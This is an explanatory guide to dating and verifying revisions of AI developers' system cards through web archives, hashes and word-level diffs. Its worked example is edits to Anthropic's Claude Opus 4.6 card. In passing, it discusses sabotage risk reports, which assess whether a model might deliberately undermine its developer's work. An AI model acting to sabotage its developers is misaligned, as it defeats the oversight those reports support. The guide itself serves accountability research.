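A collapsed list would omit capture 2, because it has the same digest as capture 1. The reader would then take March 3 as the date of the last capture of the old text, and the window for the change would grow to more than 16 days. So it makes sense to use the collapsed list to find the versions and the full list to date the change between them.

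The rule also doesn't establish how many times the text changed. The developer could have tried a third wording on March 12 and dropped it on March 15, and no capture would show it. Even two captures with the same text don't prove that the text stayed the same in between.

Other dated evidence can narrow the window. If a newspaper quoted the old sentence on March 16, and its reporter had opened the page that morning, the change happened after that. A changelog entry may give the exact day, though only if the developer recorded it accurately. Captures from another archive can also narrow the window, without relying on anyone's word.

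### Searching several archives at once

The Wayback Machine is the largest public web archive, but national libraries, governments and universities have their own. Programs can search them together using a protocol called Memento. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013), published as RFC 7089, defines the protocol. A memento is a stored copy of a page as it was at a particular time.

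Memento gives archives two standard ways to provide earlier copies of a page. A TimeGate takes an address and a date and directs the reader's program to one suitable copy. The program sends the requested date in the Accept-Datetime header, and the copy arrives with its own date in the Memento-Datetime header. The two dates often differ, because each server has its own way of choosing the best copy. A TimeMap lists all the copies a server has a record of, with their dates. The TimeMap is more useful for tracing revisions, since the reader can use it to find the last copy with the old text and the first with the new.

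An archive usually has records only of its own copies, so searching many archives at once requires an aggregator, a service that sends the same query to each archive and combines the results. This works because the archives all use the same protocol, Memento. The Internet Archive describes the Wayback Machine as fully compliant with it. Van de Sompel and colleagues also give examples from the UK's National Archives and from Wikipedia, which stores every past version of its articles. A website that keeps its own history can offer it through Memento too, so an AI developer could do this for its system cards.

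In the Heron example, suppose a university library had captured the page at noon UTC on March 15 and its copy had the old sentence. The window would shrink from eleven days to less than five, and it would be clear that the developer softened the promise after release.

Common Crawl, another nonprofit, makes large public crawls of the web and has its own index with capture times and digests. In an example from Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, a search of the October 2025 crawl finds two captures of the same page, from October 14 and October 16. Captures this close together could date a change closely, but it is a matter of luck whether a crawl visited a system card that week.

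### PDFs

System cards are often PDFs, and the archive captures a PDF separately from the page that links to it. It may have the page from March 3 but no copy of the PDF until April 2. If a reader clicks the link in the March snapshot, the replay software looks for the nearest copy of the PDF and may open the April one. The reader would then have a revised card that seems to come from release day. The timestamp in the PDF's own archive address shows when that copy was captured.

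If a developer uploads each new version of a PDF under the same name, the old version survives only if an archive or a reader saved it. The same is true if the developer withdraws the file, as Google did with a model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic's files work differently. The original card for Claude Opus 4.6 is named 0dd865075ad3132672ee0ab40b05a53f14cf5288.pdf. iter.ca's 2026 blog post *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* traces the images on Anthropic's website to a content management system called Sanity. Sanity's *Assets* explains that the system puts a hash of every uploaded file in the file's address. Editing a file changes its hash, so the new version gets a new address and the old version keeps its own. Anyone who has the old address can still open the old file.

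The blog post deals only with images, but Anthropic's PDFs probably get their names in the same way. The code published by Sanity uses a hash called SHA-1, written as 40 digits and letters, and the PDF's name has that form. A reader can test this by downloading the file and computing its SHA-1, which on a Mac takes the command `shasum` followed by the file's name. If the result matches the name in the PDF's address, Anthropic can't in practice change the file without also changing the address. A reader who has an old link could then check a copy of the file from any source against the name in the link.

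You can also run the test without downloading anything. The Wayback Machine's digests are also SHA-1 hashes, but written in Base32. In Base32, the Opus 4.6 file's name is BXMGKB222MJSM4XOBK2AWBNFH4KM6UUI. If the index lists a capture of the file with this digest, the name is a hash of the content. A different digest wouldn't rule that out, because the archive computes digests from the content as stored, which may be compressed.

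The original and revised versions of the Opus 4.6 card have different addresses, which makes them easier to compare. In the original, Anthropic wrote that it had committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". In the revised version, it wrote "all future frontier models". The new wording narrows the commitment, since a model that isn't at the frontier would no longer need a report. Anthropic logged the change on February 10, 2026, saying it matched the wording of the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. With both files, a reader can see the sentence in context and confirm that the changelog describes the change correctly.

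To check Anthropic's explanation, the reader also needs the Opus 4.5 card. Both versions of the Opus 4.6 card link to copies of that card and the Responsible Scaling Policy, each with one of these long file names. Links in later documents are therefore a good place to look for the addresses of old files, and they may lead to the version of a policy that the developer was using at the time.

The reader can also use the archive's index to find file names that nobody could guess. If an address in a query ends in `/*`, the index lists every capture whose address begins with the text before the asterisk. Running such a query on the server that holds Anthropic's PDFs, with `&filter=mimetype:application/pdf` added, should list every PDF the archive has captured there. The reader can sort them by date and open the ones from around the release. Files that the archive never captured won't be on the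 list, even if they are still on the server.

Short addresses can help show when a lab switched files. The Wayback Machine can store a redirect as a separate capture, so an old capture of Anthropic's short address for the Fable 5 card would show which file the address led to that day. If it led to one file on June 10 and another on June 12, Anthropic switched the files between those two captures. This works even if nobody captured the PDFs.

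None of this guarantees that an old file will stay online. Sanity lets its customers delete files, though copies may remain for a while on the servers that distribute them. A reader who finds a superseded card should save it straight away.

### Other places to find old text

Readers often keep copies of important documents, as Bike4Mind does with the Fable 5 card, and researchers who study system cards usually download them. Someone who published an analysis of a card within days of its release is worth emailing. For open-weight models, other people's copies of the Hugging Face or GitHub repository may preserve versions of the card that the owner has erased.

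Reporters may have earlier drafts, because companies sometimes send them material before a launch under embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. A draft can show that a company considered different wording, but not that it published that wording, so a change between the draft and the launch isn't a revision of a published document.

A draft that became public by accident shows the same limit. In March 2026, Anthropic's content system, Sanity, exposed an unpublished post about Claude Mythos, and a person using the name M1Astra saved a copy. The blog iter.ca reports that Anthropic last edited the draft on March 13, almost two weeks before the leak, so Anthropic may not have planned to publish it in that form. The blogger also found that Sanity keeps past versions of web text, for a year by default on its plans for large companies, and that anyone could read Anthropic's. Anthropic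 closed this access overnight after the blogger reported it. Anthropic may well still have a detailed record of how its pages changed, but the public can't see it.

Early coverage is often the quickest source for the original wording. Journalists, bloggers and forum users quote the sentences that surprise them, which are also the ones a developer is most likely to revise. The original Fable 5 sentence about hidden safeguards survives in such quotations. A quotation is only a fragment and may contain copying errors, so two independent quotations are much better than one.

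News articles are also becoming harder to find in archives. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. have also begun blocking the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies will collect their articles from it as training data. A reader who relies on a newspaper's quotation from a system card should keep a copy of the article as well.

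### Saving a new document on release day

It takes about ten minutes to save a new card properly, and almost everything described above becomes easier if someone has done it.

1. Save the launch post and the card's web page with Save Page Now. According to the Internet Archive's *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine*, the basic form saves a page with its images and styling but not the files it links to. With a free account, as the University of Idaho Library's *How to Use Web Archives* explains, users can also save the linked pages and a screenshot. Open the new snapshot afterwards to check that the text is there.
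2. Submit the PDF's own address separately. If the link on the page is a short address that redirects, save both the short address and the one it leads to. The Internet Archive's *The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now is New and Improved* (2019) describes a "First capture" badge, which appears if nobody has archived an address before.
3. Download the PDF and compute its hash. SHA-256 is a stronger choice than SHA-1, and the command on a Mac is `shasum -a 256` followed by the file's name. Note the hash, the address and the time in UTC.
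4. Save the page and the PDF in a second archive. Perma.cc, which Harvard's library created for legal and academic citations, is one option, though it requires an account. A site's owner can ask the Internet Archive to exclude its pages, and a second copy protects against that.
5. Post the hash somewhere public, such as a forum or social media site that dates its posts. Anyone who later receives the PDF can then confirm that it is the file from that day.

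Saving the document once preserves the original text but doesn't show when it later changed. Repeating the first two steps every few days gives a later date on which the old text was still up, and may catch short-lived versions. For example, someone who saved the Fable 5 card on June 9, June 12 and June 26 would have all three versions.

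## Third step: test whether the snapshot can be trusted

A snapshot is usually good evidence of what a page contained. But the page on screen may differ from what the archive stored, and the site may have sent the archive a different version from the one other visitors saw. Most of these problems are accidents, and a reader can check for them in a few minutes. PDFs avoid many of them because they hold text, tables and charts in one file. If the archive has a system card as both a web page and a PDF, the PDF is more reliable.

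### Pages assembled from different days

The date at the top of a replayed page applies only to its text, and the images can be years older or newer. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) describes a weather forecast that the Internet Archive captured on December 9, 2004. The text lists current conditions as light drizzle, but the satellite image next to it has no clouds because the archive captured the image nine months later. Of the page's 128 embedded parts, the archive captured the oldest almost two months before the text and the newest 8.1 years after it. The page had no warning that the dates differed.

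The same researchers then measured how common this is. Their sample was 82,425 archived pages, according to Ainsworth's summary of the work, *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Composite Mementos* (2015). *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) reports that at most 38.7% of the pages consisted of parts that had all existed together at the time of capture, and at most 17.9% were also complete. Taking missing parts from other archives filled some of the gaps but mixed the dates further.

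These figures are less alarming for model cards, because a page fails the test if even one logo or advertisement comes from another week, and that doesn't change the wording of a safety commitment. Mixing content from different dates matters when the evidence is an image, such as a bar chart of benchmark scores.

To check a chart, a reader can click "About this capture" in the Wayback Machine, which lists when the archive captured each part of the page. A later date doesn't necessarily mean that the chart is the wrong one. Servers often send a "last modified" time along with a file, and Ainsworth and colleagues use it to decide whether the part belongs to the page. Suppose the archive captured the Heron page on March 9 and its score chart on March 20:

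| Last-modified time of the chart | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The chart already existed in this form on March 9, so it belongs to the page. |
| March 15 | The developer changed the file after March 9, so the page had a different chart or none. |
| None | The chart probably doesn't belong to the page, because servers tend to omit this time for content they generate on request. |

If the archive had captured the chart before March 9, the developer could have replaced it in the meantime, so the question would remain unanswered. The last-modified time comes from the developer's server, and re-uploading an identical file can reset it.

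Anthropic's images are easier to check because an edited file gets a new address. Even if the archive saved an image later than the page that links to it, the image should still be the one the page showed when it was archived.

### Charts and tables drawn by scripts

On many sites, the server first sends a page with little content, and scripts in the page then load the rest as data from other addresses. An archive may capture the page on one day and the data on another. CNN began building its home page this way in April 2015. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, 2023) reports that almost 15,000 captures from the next fifteen months had a gap of more than two days between the page and the data for the stories below the main one. These snapshots show a page from one day with stories from another.

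The same fault in a launch post could hide the revision a reader is looking for. If a script draws the benchmark table, a September snapshot might display November's scores, and the reader would conclude that the developer had never changed them.

A reader can search for the score in the `id_` copy, which is the page as the archive received it. If the score is there, even inside a block of code, the developer's server sent it with the page. If it isn't, a script probably fetched it. The network panel in a browser's developer tools lists every file the page loads, and each archived file has its own 14-digit timestamp. A file that comes straight from the developer's site contains today's data.

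The Wayback Machine now makes browsers block most content from outside the archive, so a table in one of its snapshots is more likely to be empty than to show current scores. An empty table doesn't mean the developer deleted the scores.

### One address, several texts

A server can send visitors different text depending on their country, whether they have logged in, or an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. An archive's crawler normally visits without logging in and from whatever country its computers are in. Its copy can therefore be accurate and still differ from what a customer in Paris saw the same morning.

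These differences can look like revisions. Suppose four captures of the Heron card over two days alternate between "will test" and "aim to involve". The developer may have revised the wording three times, but more likely its server was sending out two versions at once. A different language, currency or cookie notice is another sign that the captures come from different regions. A copy from an archive in another country, such as Portugal's Arquivo, or one saved by an ordinary visitor at the time can help show whether the card was revised.

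A site's owner can also do this on purpose. For *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) had eight web archives capture specially prepared websites. They found that a server could learn to recognize the crawlers of all eight, though archive.today's were the hardest to identify. The owner could then block the archive or send it different text from what people see.

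### Snapshots that display altered content

In some cases people can change what an old snapshot displays without breaking into the archive. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this in *Rewriting History* (2017) on a 2011 snapshot of Reuters' home page. They replaced a headline and a picture with their own, and everyone who opened the snapshot saw the false version until the researchers disabled the change. Most of their methods changed only what the reader's browser displayed, not the stored copy.

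Lerner's dissertation also reports how many sites had the weakness. Of 2,692 sites that had been among the 500 most popular, 73% had snapshots vulnerable to at least one attack, as did 80% of 7,000 sites sampled from the top million. The shares fell to 38% and 65% for the most serious attacks, in which someone could take over the whole page without having prepared anything before the capture. Of 840 snapshots that lawyers, courts and federal agencies had cited in legal documents, 57 were vulnerable, 37 of them to a complete takeover.

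For any given snapshot, only the owners of certain web domains connected with the page could carry out an attack, and the researchers knew of no case in which anyone had. They told the Internet Archive before publishing, and it quickly added the instruction that stops browsers from loading most outside content and began to display the capture time of each part of a page.

This didn't fully solve the problem. Kirchner and colleagues found all eight archives vulnerable to at least one kind of manipulation. In seven, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, site owners could change how existing snapshots of their own pages looked. The researchers reported their findings in April 2025, and Perma.cc released fixes for the most serious problem within the month. The Internet Archive told the researchers in mid-May that it was still considering the findings.

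In principle, an AI developer could alter how its old launch posts appear in an archive. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so, and it would be an odd risk to take for a benchmark score. Before accusing a company of rewriting a page, or clearing it, a reader can easily rule out most of these tricks by opening the `id_` copy in a text editor, which displays the stored text without running any scripts. If the server sent the crawler false text, only a copy from someone other than the archive can reveal it.

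### An archive that altered its own copies

Of the archives Kirchner and colleagues studied, only Archive.today had snapshots that a site's owner could not change afterwards. It removes scripts and saves only how the finished page looks. But the public doesn't know who runs it, and in February 2026 Wikipedia's editors found evidence that its operator had changed stored pages.

The discovery came out of a quarrel between the operator of archive.today and Jani Patokallio, a blogger who had looked into who owned the site. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* describes how archive.today added code to its CAPTCHA page that used visitors' computers to flood Patokallio's blog with requests. While Wikipedia's editors were discussing this, evidence emerged on February 18 that someone had edited several snapshots, replacing an alias of the operator with Patokallio's name.

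The editors decided on February 20 to stop using the site, block new links to it and remove the existing ones. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, cites a news report that put the number of links at 695,000.

Nobody has reported that archive.today altered a copy of an AI developer's page, and the known edits were part of a personal dispute. But a reader can't detect such edits from a single snapshot, because the operator controls both the text and the date. Archive.today's copies can still show a reader what to look for, but they now deserve about as much trust as a stranger's screenshot. A reader who finds an old sentence there should look for it in another archive before relying on it.

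### Gaps, removals and blocked crawlers

Archives also lose copies, or never make them. In October 2024, attackers broke into the Internet Archive, defaced its front page and stole the login details of 31 million accounts, as Kirchner and colleagues recount. The Wayback Machine was offline for several days. WebCite, an archive designed for scholarly citations, was unavailable from October 2021 to June 2023, so anyone who had saved a document only there could not access it during that time. WebCite no longer accepts new pages.

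Site owners can prevent captures too. They can block the Internet Archive's crawler or ask the archive to exclude their pages, which also hides earlier copies. Techdirt reports that more than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the archive's access. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, writes in his Techdirt reply, *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), that Reddit does so as well. Reddit's limits matter for model cards because people often quote and discuss them there on release day.

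It isn't established whether any AI developer's site does the same. Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which volunteers maintain, is a good place to look, but it changes often. They revised it more than 130 times between December 2025 and August 2026. A reader can also test a particular site directly:

1. Search for the page in the Wayback Machine. If the archive has excluded the site, a message appears in place of the calendar.
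2. Query the index for recent captures without filtering by status code. A run of 403 codes means that the server refused the crawler's requests.
3. Open the site's robots.txt file, in which owners list the crawlers they don't want. For Heron this would be at `heron.example/robots.txt`. The file is only a request, so an archive may ignore it, and a server may block crawlers that the file doesn't mention.

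Many pages have no snapshot even when nobody blocks archiving. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked a large sample of web addresses and found 72% of them in the Wayback Machine. Another 18% were still online but had no copy there. If the pages still online had been deleted then, about a quarter of them would have left no trace in the Wayback Machine.

The lack of a snapshot from the week of a model's release doesn't show whether the developer edited the page, and it isn't evidence of a cover-up.

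### How US courts treat snapshots

The tests courts use to decide how far to trust web archives are also useful outside court. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an exhibit must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim it is. For a web page, the usual questions are what was on the site, whether the exhibit reproduces it accurately, and whether the site's owner was responsible for it. Rule 902 lists exhibits that need no supporting witness. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017) discuss websites under both rules and include government sites among those that can qualify under Rule 902.

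Snapshots from the Wayback Machine generally need someone to vouch for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (Second Circuit, 2018), prosecutors accused Fabio Gasperini of infecting more than 155,000 computers and making them click on advertisements on his own websites. They offered the Wayback Machine's copies of those sites as evidence. The Internet Archive's office manager explained to the jury how the archive captures pages and confirmed that the prosecutors' screenshots matched its records.

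The appeals court held that this was enough. It had let a judge exclude snapshots in an earlier civil case, *Novak v. Tucows*, but it said that case was different because nobody had testified about where the snapshots came from. In both cases the court considered only whether the trial judge's decision was permissible, so *Gasperini* doesn't require judges to admit every snapshot that comes with a witness. Gasperini's lawyers could question the manager about the archive's reliability, and the jury could decide how much weight to give the snapshots.

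In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), the Fifth Circuit rejected a Wayback Machine copy offered without a witness. Davie Shoring had won an auction for a housing module with a bid of $177,500 and then refused to pay. It argued that the auction's terms limited damages to 20% of the bid. To prove the terms, it asked the trial judge to take judicial notice of the archived copy, which means accepting something as fact without further proof. The judge agreed, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that a private archive "falls short of being a source whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

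The Fifth Circuit objected that nobody had authenticated the snapshot, but did not find that it was wrong. In a footnote, the court pointed out that the Internet Archive provides affidavits for this purpose. In its standard affidavit, the archive describes how the Wayback Machine works, attaches copies of the pages, and warns that the date applies to a page's main file and not to the images, the problem Ainsworth and colleagues measured. Other federal appeals courts had not directly decided whether judges can take judicial notice of snapshots, and trial judges have disagreed.

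Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have made live testimony less necessary. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an automated process produced a record accurately. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of digital files, and the certifier usually compares hashes to show that a copy matches the original. A reader who saved a system card and computed its hash on release day would find it easier to authenticate the copy in a lawsuit over the card's wording.

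### What a snapshot proves

Even a reliable snapshot proves only what the developer's server sent to the archive at a certain time, not who wrote or changed the text, why, or how many people read it.

In the Heron example, the captures from March 9 and March 20 show that the developer's promise about outside experts became weaker between those dates. They don't show whether a lawyer or a web editor made the change, or whether that person thought the two phrases meant the same thing. A careful reader would write "Between March 9 and March 20, the developer replaced 'will test' with 'aim to involve'". "The developer abandoned outside testing" is a claim about the developer's conduct, which needs other evidence.

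How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence for the old text | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| One screenshot | Anyone can edit a picture, or change the text in their own browser before taking it. |
| Quotations or screenshots that two people posted separately at the time | Both may have left out the context, or copied from the same source. |
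| One snapshot, viewed in the archive | Some parts may come from other days, and scripts may have changed the display. |
| The same snapshot, with the wording confirmed in the stored text | The server may have sent the crawler a different text from the one visitors saw. |
| The same wording in two archives that captured the page independently | Both crawlers may have received an unusual version, though this is unlikely. |
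| The same file in two independent archives, with a hash that matches one a reader posted at the time | Very little, as far as the content is concerned. |

Two archives count as independent only if each requested the page from the developer's server. If one copied its version from the other, the second copy is not additional evidence of what the page said.

A hash works best for a PDF or another single file. Saving the same replayed page twice often gives two different hashes, because its images and scripts can come from different captures each time. A hash can show that two files are identical, but it contains no date, so the date must come from the archive's timestamp or from the public post where the reader shared the hash.

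Captures of the old text are usually the hardest to get, because the new text is still online and anyone can save it. For a corrected typo, one snapshot is enough if the wording is confirmed in the stored text. Someone who claims that a company has weakened a safety commitment should try to find snapshots in two independent archives, and a matching hash if the document is a PDF.

### How to cite a version

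Many people cite a model card only by its live address. The citation can fail because the page disappears (link rot) or because its content changes while the address still works (content drift).

Estimates of link rot vary widely. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available, while the marketing software company Ahrefs found that 66% of links from that year were dead. Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of sample. A 2014 *Harvard Law Review* article, cited in the National Law Journal's *5th Circuit Raises Bar for Website Snapshots* (2022), reported that nearly half of the web pages cited in Supreme Court opinions were no longer at the address given.

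Content drift is the bigger danger for model cards, because a reader who follows the link gets no error message. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) compared web pages that scholars had cited with archived copies from around the time of the citation, and found that the content had drifted for more than 75% of the references. Studies that only count broken links miss this. The Internet Archive's 2026 study, for example, checked only status codes, so it would have counted a completely rewritten page as alive.

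A citation that identifies one version of a card needs four things: the title, the version date, the address of a snapshot and a hash. For a PDF of the Heron card, it might look like this:

`Heron Model Card, version of March 3, 2026. Captured March 9, 2026, 02:40 UTC. web.archive.org/web/20260309024000/heron.example/card.pdf. SHA-256: [64 digits and letters]`

The version date is the date of the last logged change, not the date on the cover. If the document has no date, it is better to write "undated" and rely on the capture time than to guess. The hash should be computed from the saved file. In running text, its first dozen characters are enough to tell two versions apart, and the full hash can go in a note.

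A Wayback Machine address contains the original address, so a reader can still try the live page or another archive if the snapshot disappears. A Perma.cc address has only a short code, so a citation to a Perma.cc copy should also give the original address.

To cite a revision, a writer needs two snapshots, the last one with the old text and the first one with the new text. For Heron's promise about outside experts, those are the captures from March 9 and March 20. Citing both lets readers see what changed and how precisely the writer can date it.

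## Fourth step: compare the versions and discard the noise

A reader with two trustworthy copies of a document can use a computer to produce a diff, a list of the differences between them. The first diff of a system card usually looks unusable. For example, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and had logged nine changes by March 6, but a plain comparison of the two files flags almost every line.

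Most diff programs compare texts line by line. They look for the longest series of lines that both texts share in the same order, and report every other line as deleted from the old text or added to the new one. This works well for computer code, where line breaks rarely move, but in a PDF, an added word pushes the words after it onto later lines. When Anthropic added "frontier" to a sentence in section 1.2.3, most of the paragraph's line breaks moved. Anthropic made two other small edits there, and a line-by-line diff reports all six old lines as deleted and seven new lines as added.

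### How to compare two versions

1. Extract the text of both files with the same program and the same settings, because two programs can read one PDF differently. The free tool pdftotext does this with `pdftotext old.pdf old.txt`. For a web page, start from the `id_` copy and strip out the code around the text.
2. Remove the traces of the layout. Delete page numbers and repeated headers, rejoin words that a hyphen splits across two lines, and make spaces and quotation marks uniform. Then join each paragraph into a single line.
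3. Divide both texts at their headings and compare each section with its counterpart. That way, a new paragraph in one section can't throw off the comparison of the next.
4. Run a diff that compares words instead of lines. The command `git diff --no-index --word-diff old.txt new.txt` puts deleted words in square brackets and added words in curly ones. Microsoft Word's Compare function does the same job and produces a redline, a copy of the new version with the changes marked.
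5. Open both PDFs side by side and compare the tables and figures by eye.
6. Match every difference to an entry in the changelog, and every entry to a difference.

Discarding the noise takes the most judgment. In the text of the March 6 file, invisible characters surround nearly every line, and in places they replace the spaces next to links. Deleting them turns "the final snapshot" into "thefinalsnapshot", so it is better to replace each one with a space and then reduce repeated spaces to one. The new changelog also takes up its own page, which raises every later page number by one and changes every entry in the five-page contents list.

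Cleanup can easily remove too much. Extraction often puts a table cell on its own line, so a rule that deletes every line containing only a number can delete scores along with page numbers. It helps to keep the untouched files and check them before reporting a difference.

Footnote markers can look like changes to scores. The original card lists a score of 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a long-document test, followed by a superscript 12 for a footnote. Text extraction turns this into "70.012" in the original and "70.0 12" in the March file, so a diff reports a new number even though Anthropic didn't change it.

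Headings can move or change too. The tests required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are in chapter 7 of the Opus 4.5 card and chapter 8 of the Opus 4.6 card, so someone comparing the two cards has to match sections by title. Between versions of the Opus 4.6 card, section 2.8 kept its number but its title changed from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified", so matching by number works better there.

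A diff also shows a moved passage as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. On December 5, 2025, Anthropic moved some information about selection criteria from the results to the details within the staff survey section of the Opus 4.5 card. Someone who saw only the deletion might think Anthropic had withdrawn the information. Searching the whole new version for a missing sentence can show whether the developer moved it rather than deleted it.

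### The reworded commitment

A word-by-word diff reduces the paragraph in section 1.2.3 of the Opus 4.6 card to three edits:

`In the [-model-]{+system+} card for Claude Opus 4.5`

`for all future {+frontier+} models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities`

`{+(Update 2/10/26: Read the Sabotage Risk Report here.)+}`

The second edit is the important one because it narrows Anthropic's promise to write sabotage risk reports, which assess the danger that a model will deliberately undermine its developer's work. If we compare only the files from February 5 and February 10, Anthropic seems to have weakened a safety commitment within five days of releasing the model.

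Anthropic justified the edit by pointing to the Opus 4.5 card, where it originally promised reports for "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities". This explanation mostly holds, because the original promise included the word "frontier" and Anthropic had made the promise broader by misquoting it on February 5.

But the correction isn't an exact match either, because it leaves out "clearly". The three wordings would treat some models differently:

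| Wording | A cheap model that beats Opus 4.5 but is not at the frontier | A frontier model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 card | No report | Probably no report |
| Opus 4.6 card, February 5 | Report | Report |
| Opus 4.6 card, from February 10 | No report | Report |

The corrected sentence is still stricter than the promise it describes because it leaves out the word "clearly." If Anthropic later releases a frontier model that is slightly better than Opus 4.5 and doesn't write a report, the two cards would support different conclusions about whether it kept the promise. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that it was making the commitment to avoid difficult calls about models close to a capability threshold, but deciding whether one model "clearly" exceeds another can also be difficult.

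None of this affected Opus 4.6 itself, for which Anthropic published a report on February 10. This copy of the Opus 4.5 card includes revisions up to December 5, 2025. Its changelog lists no edit to the sentence, but only the November 24 file could confirm that the wording is original.

### The changed scores

Anthropic lists four changed scores in the March 6 changelog:

| Test | Old score | New score | Where the card gives it |
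|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, without tools | 70.7% | 70.6% | In the text |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Only in a chart |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Only in charts |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | In the text, rounded to 86.8% and 86.6% |

A text comparison finds only the first and last of these, because the other two scores are in images and pdftotext doesn't extract text from images. A reader who has the changelog knows to compare the BrowseComp charts (page 38 of the original, page 39 of the revision) and the Humanity's Last Exam charts (page 41 of the original, page 42 of the revision).

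Without a changelog, a reader would have to check every chart in a document of more than 200 pages. The pdfimages tool can shorten the work by saving the pictures from each PDF as separate files. Only pictures whose hashes differ need a closer look, and some of those may differ only because the developer's software compressed them again.

The correction to MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, changed the score of the older model, Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had included for comparison. The changelog entry gives the test and the two numbers but not the model, which makes the correction look more significant than it is. The score for Opus 4.6 is 73.9% in both versions. On release day, the summary table at the start of the same chapter already listed 70.6% for Opus 4.5, so a reader could have found the error by comparing the figures within the card.

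The other three changes have the same cause. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require searching the web for obscure facts, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions. A model with web access may come across the answers on pages that discuss the test. Anthropic searches the records of each run for this and marks such answers wrong. After release, it improved the detection software and found cases that the first version had missed.

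Readers can check whether the new scores follow from the explanation. One BrowseComp question is worth 1/1,266, or about 0.08 percentage points, so a score with two decimal places corresponds to exactly one number of correct answers. Anthropic reports that it marked three more of the single agent's answers wrong:

1,063 / 1,266 = 83.97%

1,060 / 1,266 = 83.73%

This matches the drop of 0.24 points. In the multi-agent test, the software flagged eleven answers. Anthropic blocked the pages with the leaked answers and ran those eleven questions again, and the model still got eight right:

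1,099 / 1,266 = 86.81%

(1,099 − 11 + 8) / 1,266 = 1,096 / 1,266 = 86.57%

Anthropic reports its Humanity's Last Exam score to only one decimal place, so 53.1% on 2,500 questions means 1,327 or 1,328 correct answers. Subtracting the three answers that Anthropic newly marked wrong leaves 1,324 or 1,325, and both round to 53.0%. All three revisions are therefore consistent with Anthropic's account of them.

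The two revised scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic let the multi-agent system retry its flagged questions but marked the single agent's flagged answers wrong. Had it marked all eleven flagged multi-agent answers wrong too, the multi-agent score would be 1,088 / 1,266, or 85.94%, and the lead over the single agent would shrink from 2.84 points to 2.21. Anthropic disclosed both methods in the changelog.

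The same goes for a chart showing how accuracy rises as the model is allowed more tokens. Anthropic rechecked only the single agent's best result, so the highest point on the chart was checked more strictly than the others. The effect is probably tiny, since the recheck lowered that result by only three answers.

A changed number is a reason to check any sentence that depends on it. In both versions, Anthropic writes that the multi-agent system beats the best single agent by 2.8%. That is still correct because both scores fell by three answers. A reader who subtracts the rounded scores, 83.7 from 86.6, gets 2.9 and might wrongly suspect that Anthropic forgot to update the sentence.

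### Whether the changelog is complete

A comparison of the February 5 and March 6 files, covering roughly the first quarter of the card (the cover to section 3.1.3.2), shows one edit that Anthropic didn't log. Anthropic added a missing space after "Figure" in the captions of two BrowseComp charts, probably while replacing the charts.

The changelog records every change of meaning in that quarter, which includes all the sections the changelog lists by number. The entries for February 6 and 10 are the same in the February 10 and March files, so Anthropic hadn't rewritten them by March. The comparison doesn't cover the chapters on alignment and dangerous capabilities, where an unlogged edit would matter most. Those chapters need the same comparison before anyone can call the changelog complete.

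Even a complete changelog can make an important change look minor. On February 6, Anthropic logged the change from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" next to an entry about capital letters in footnotes. Both test how well a model operates a computer, but OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of OSWorld, so the new name changes which published scores a reader should compare with Opus 4.6's 72.7%. The new name also applies to the older models in the same table, including Opus 4.5 at 66.3%. The contents list of the Opus 4.5 card, as revised through December 2025, still has "OSWorld", so a reader of both cards could think Anthropic used two different tests.

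An earlier version can also clear a developer of suspicion. In the contents list of the March 6 version, the sections on biological risk skip from 8.2.4.2 to 8.2.4.4, as if Anthropic had removed one. The original has the same gap, so Anthropic didn't delete a section after publication. In the Opus 4.5 card, the section in that position is about evading the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic may have dropped it while preparing the new card and forgotten to renumber the rest.

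A diff doesn't show errors that both versions share. On a search test called DeepSearchQA, Anthropic reports 92.5% for several agents and 91.3% for the best single agent, and calls this an improvement of 1.4 points. The difference is 1.2 points, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy. The sentence is identical in the February and March versions. Such an error isn't evidence about revisions, but it shows that a number can still be wrong after four rounds of corrections.

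### Automated trackers

Some services do this comparison automatically. ConductAtlas, which flagged a replaced link on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 page, monitors 838 documents, mostly terms of service and privacy policies. One person, Leshane Jackson, operates it and was setting up a company for it in April 2026, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026). It earns money from subscriptions, lets anyone browse its archive for free, and describes itself as independent of the companies it tracks.

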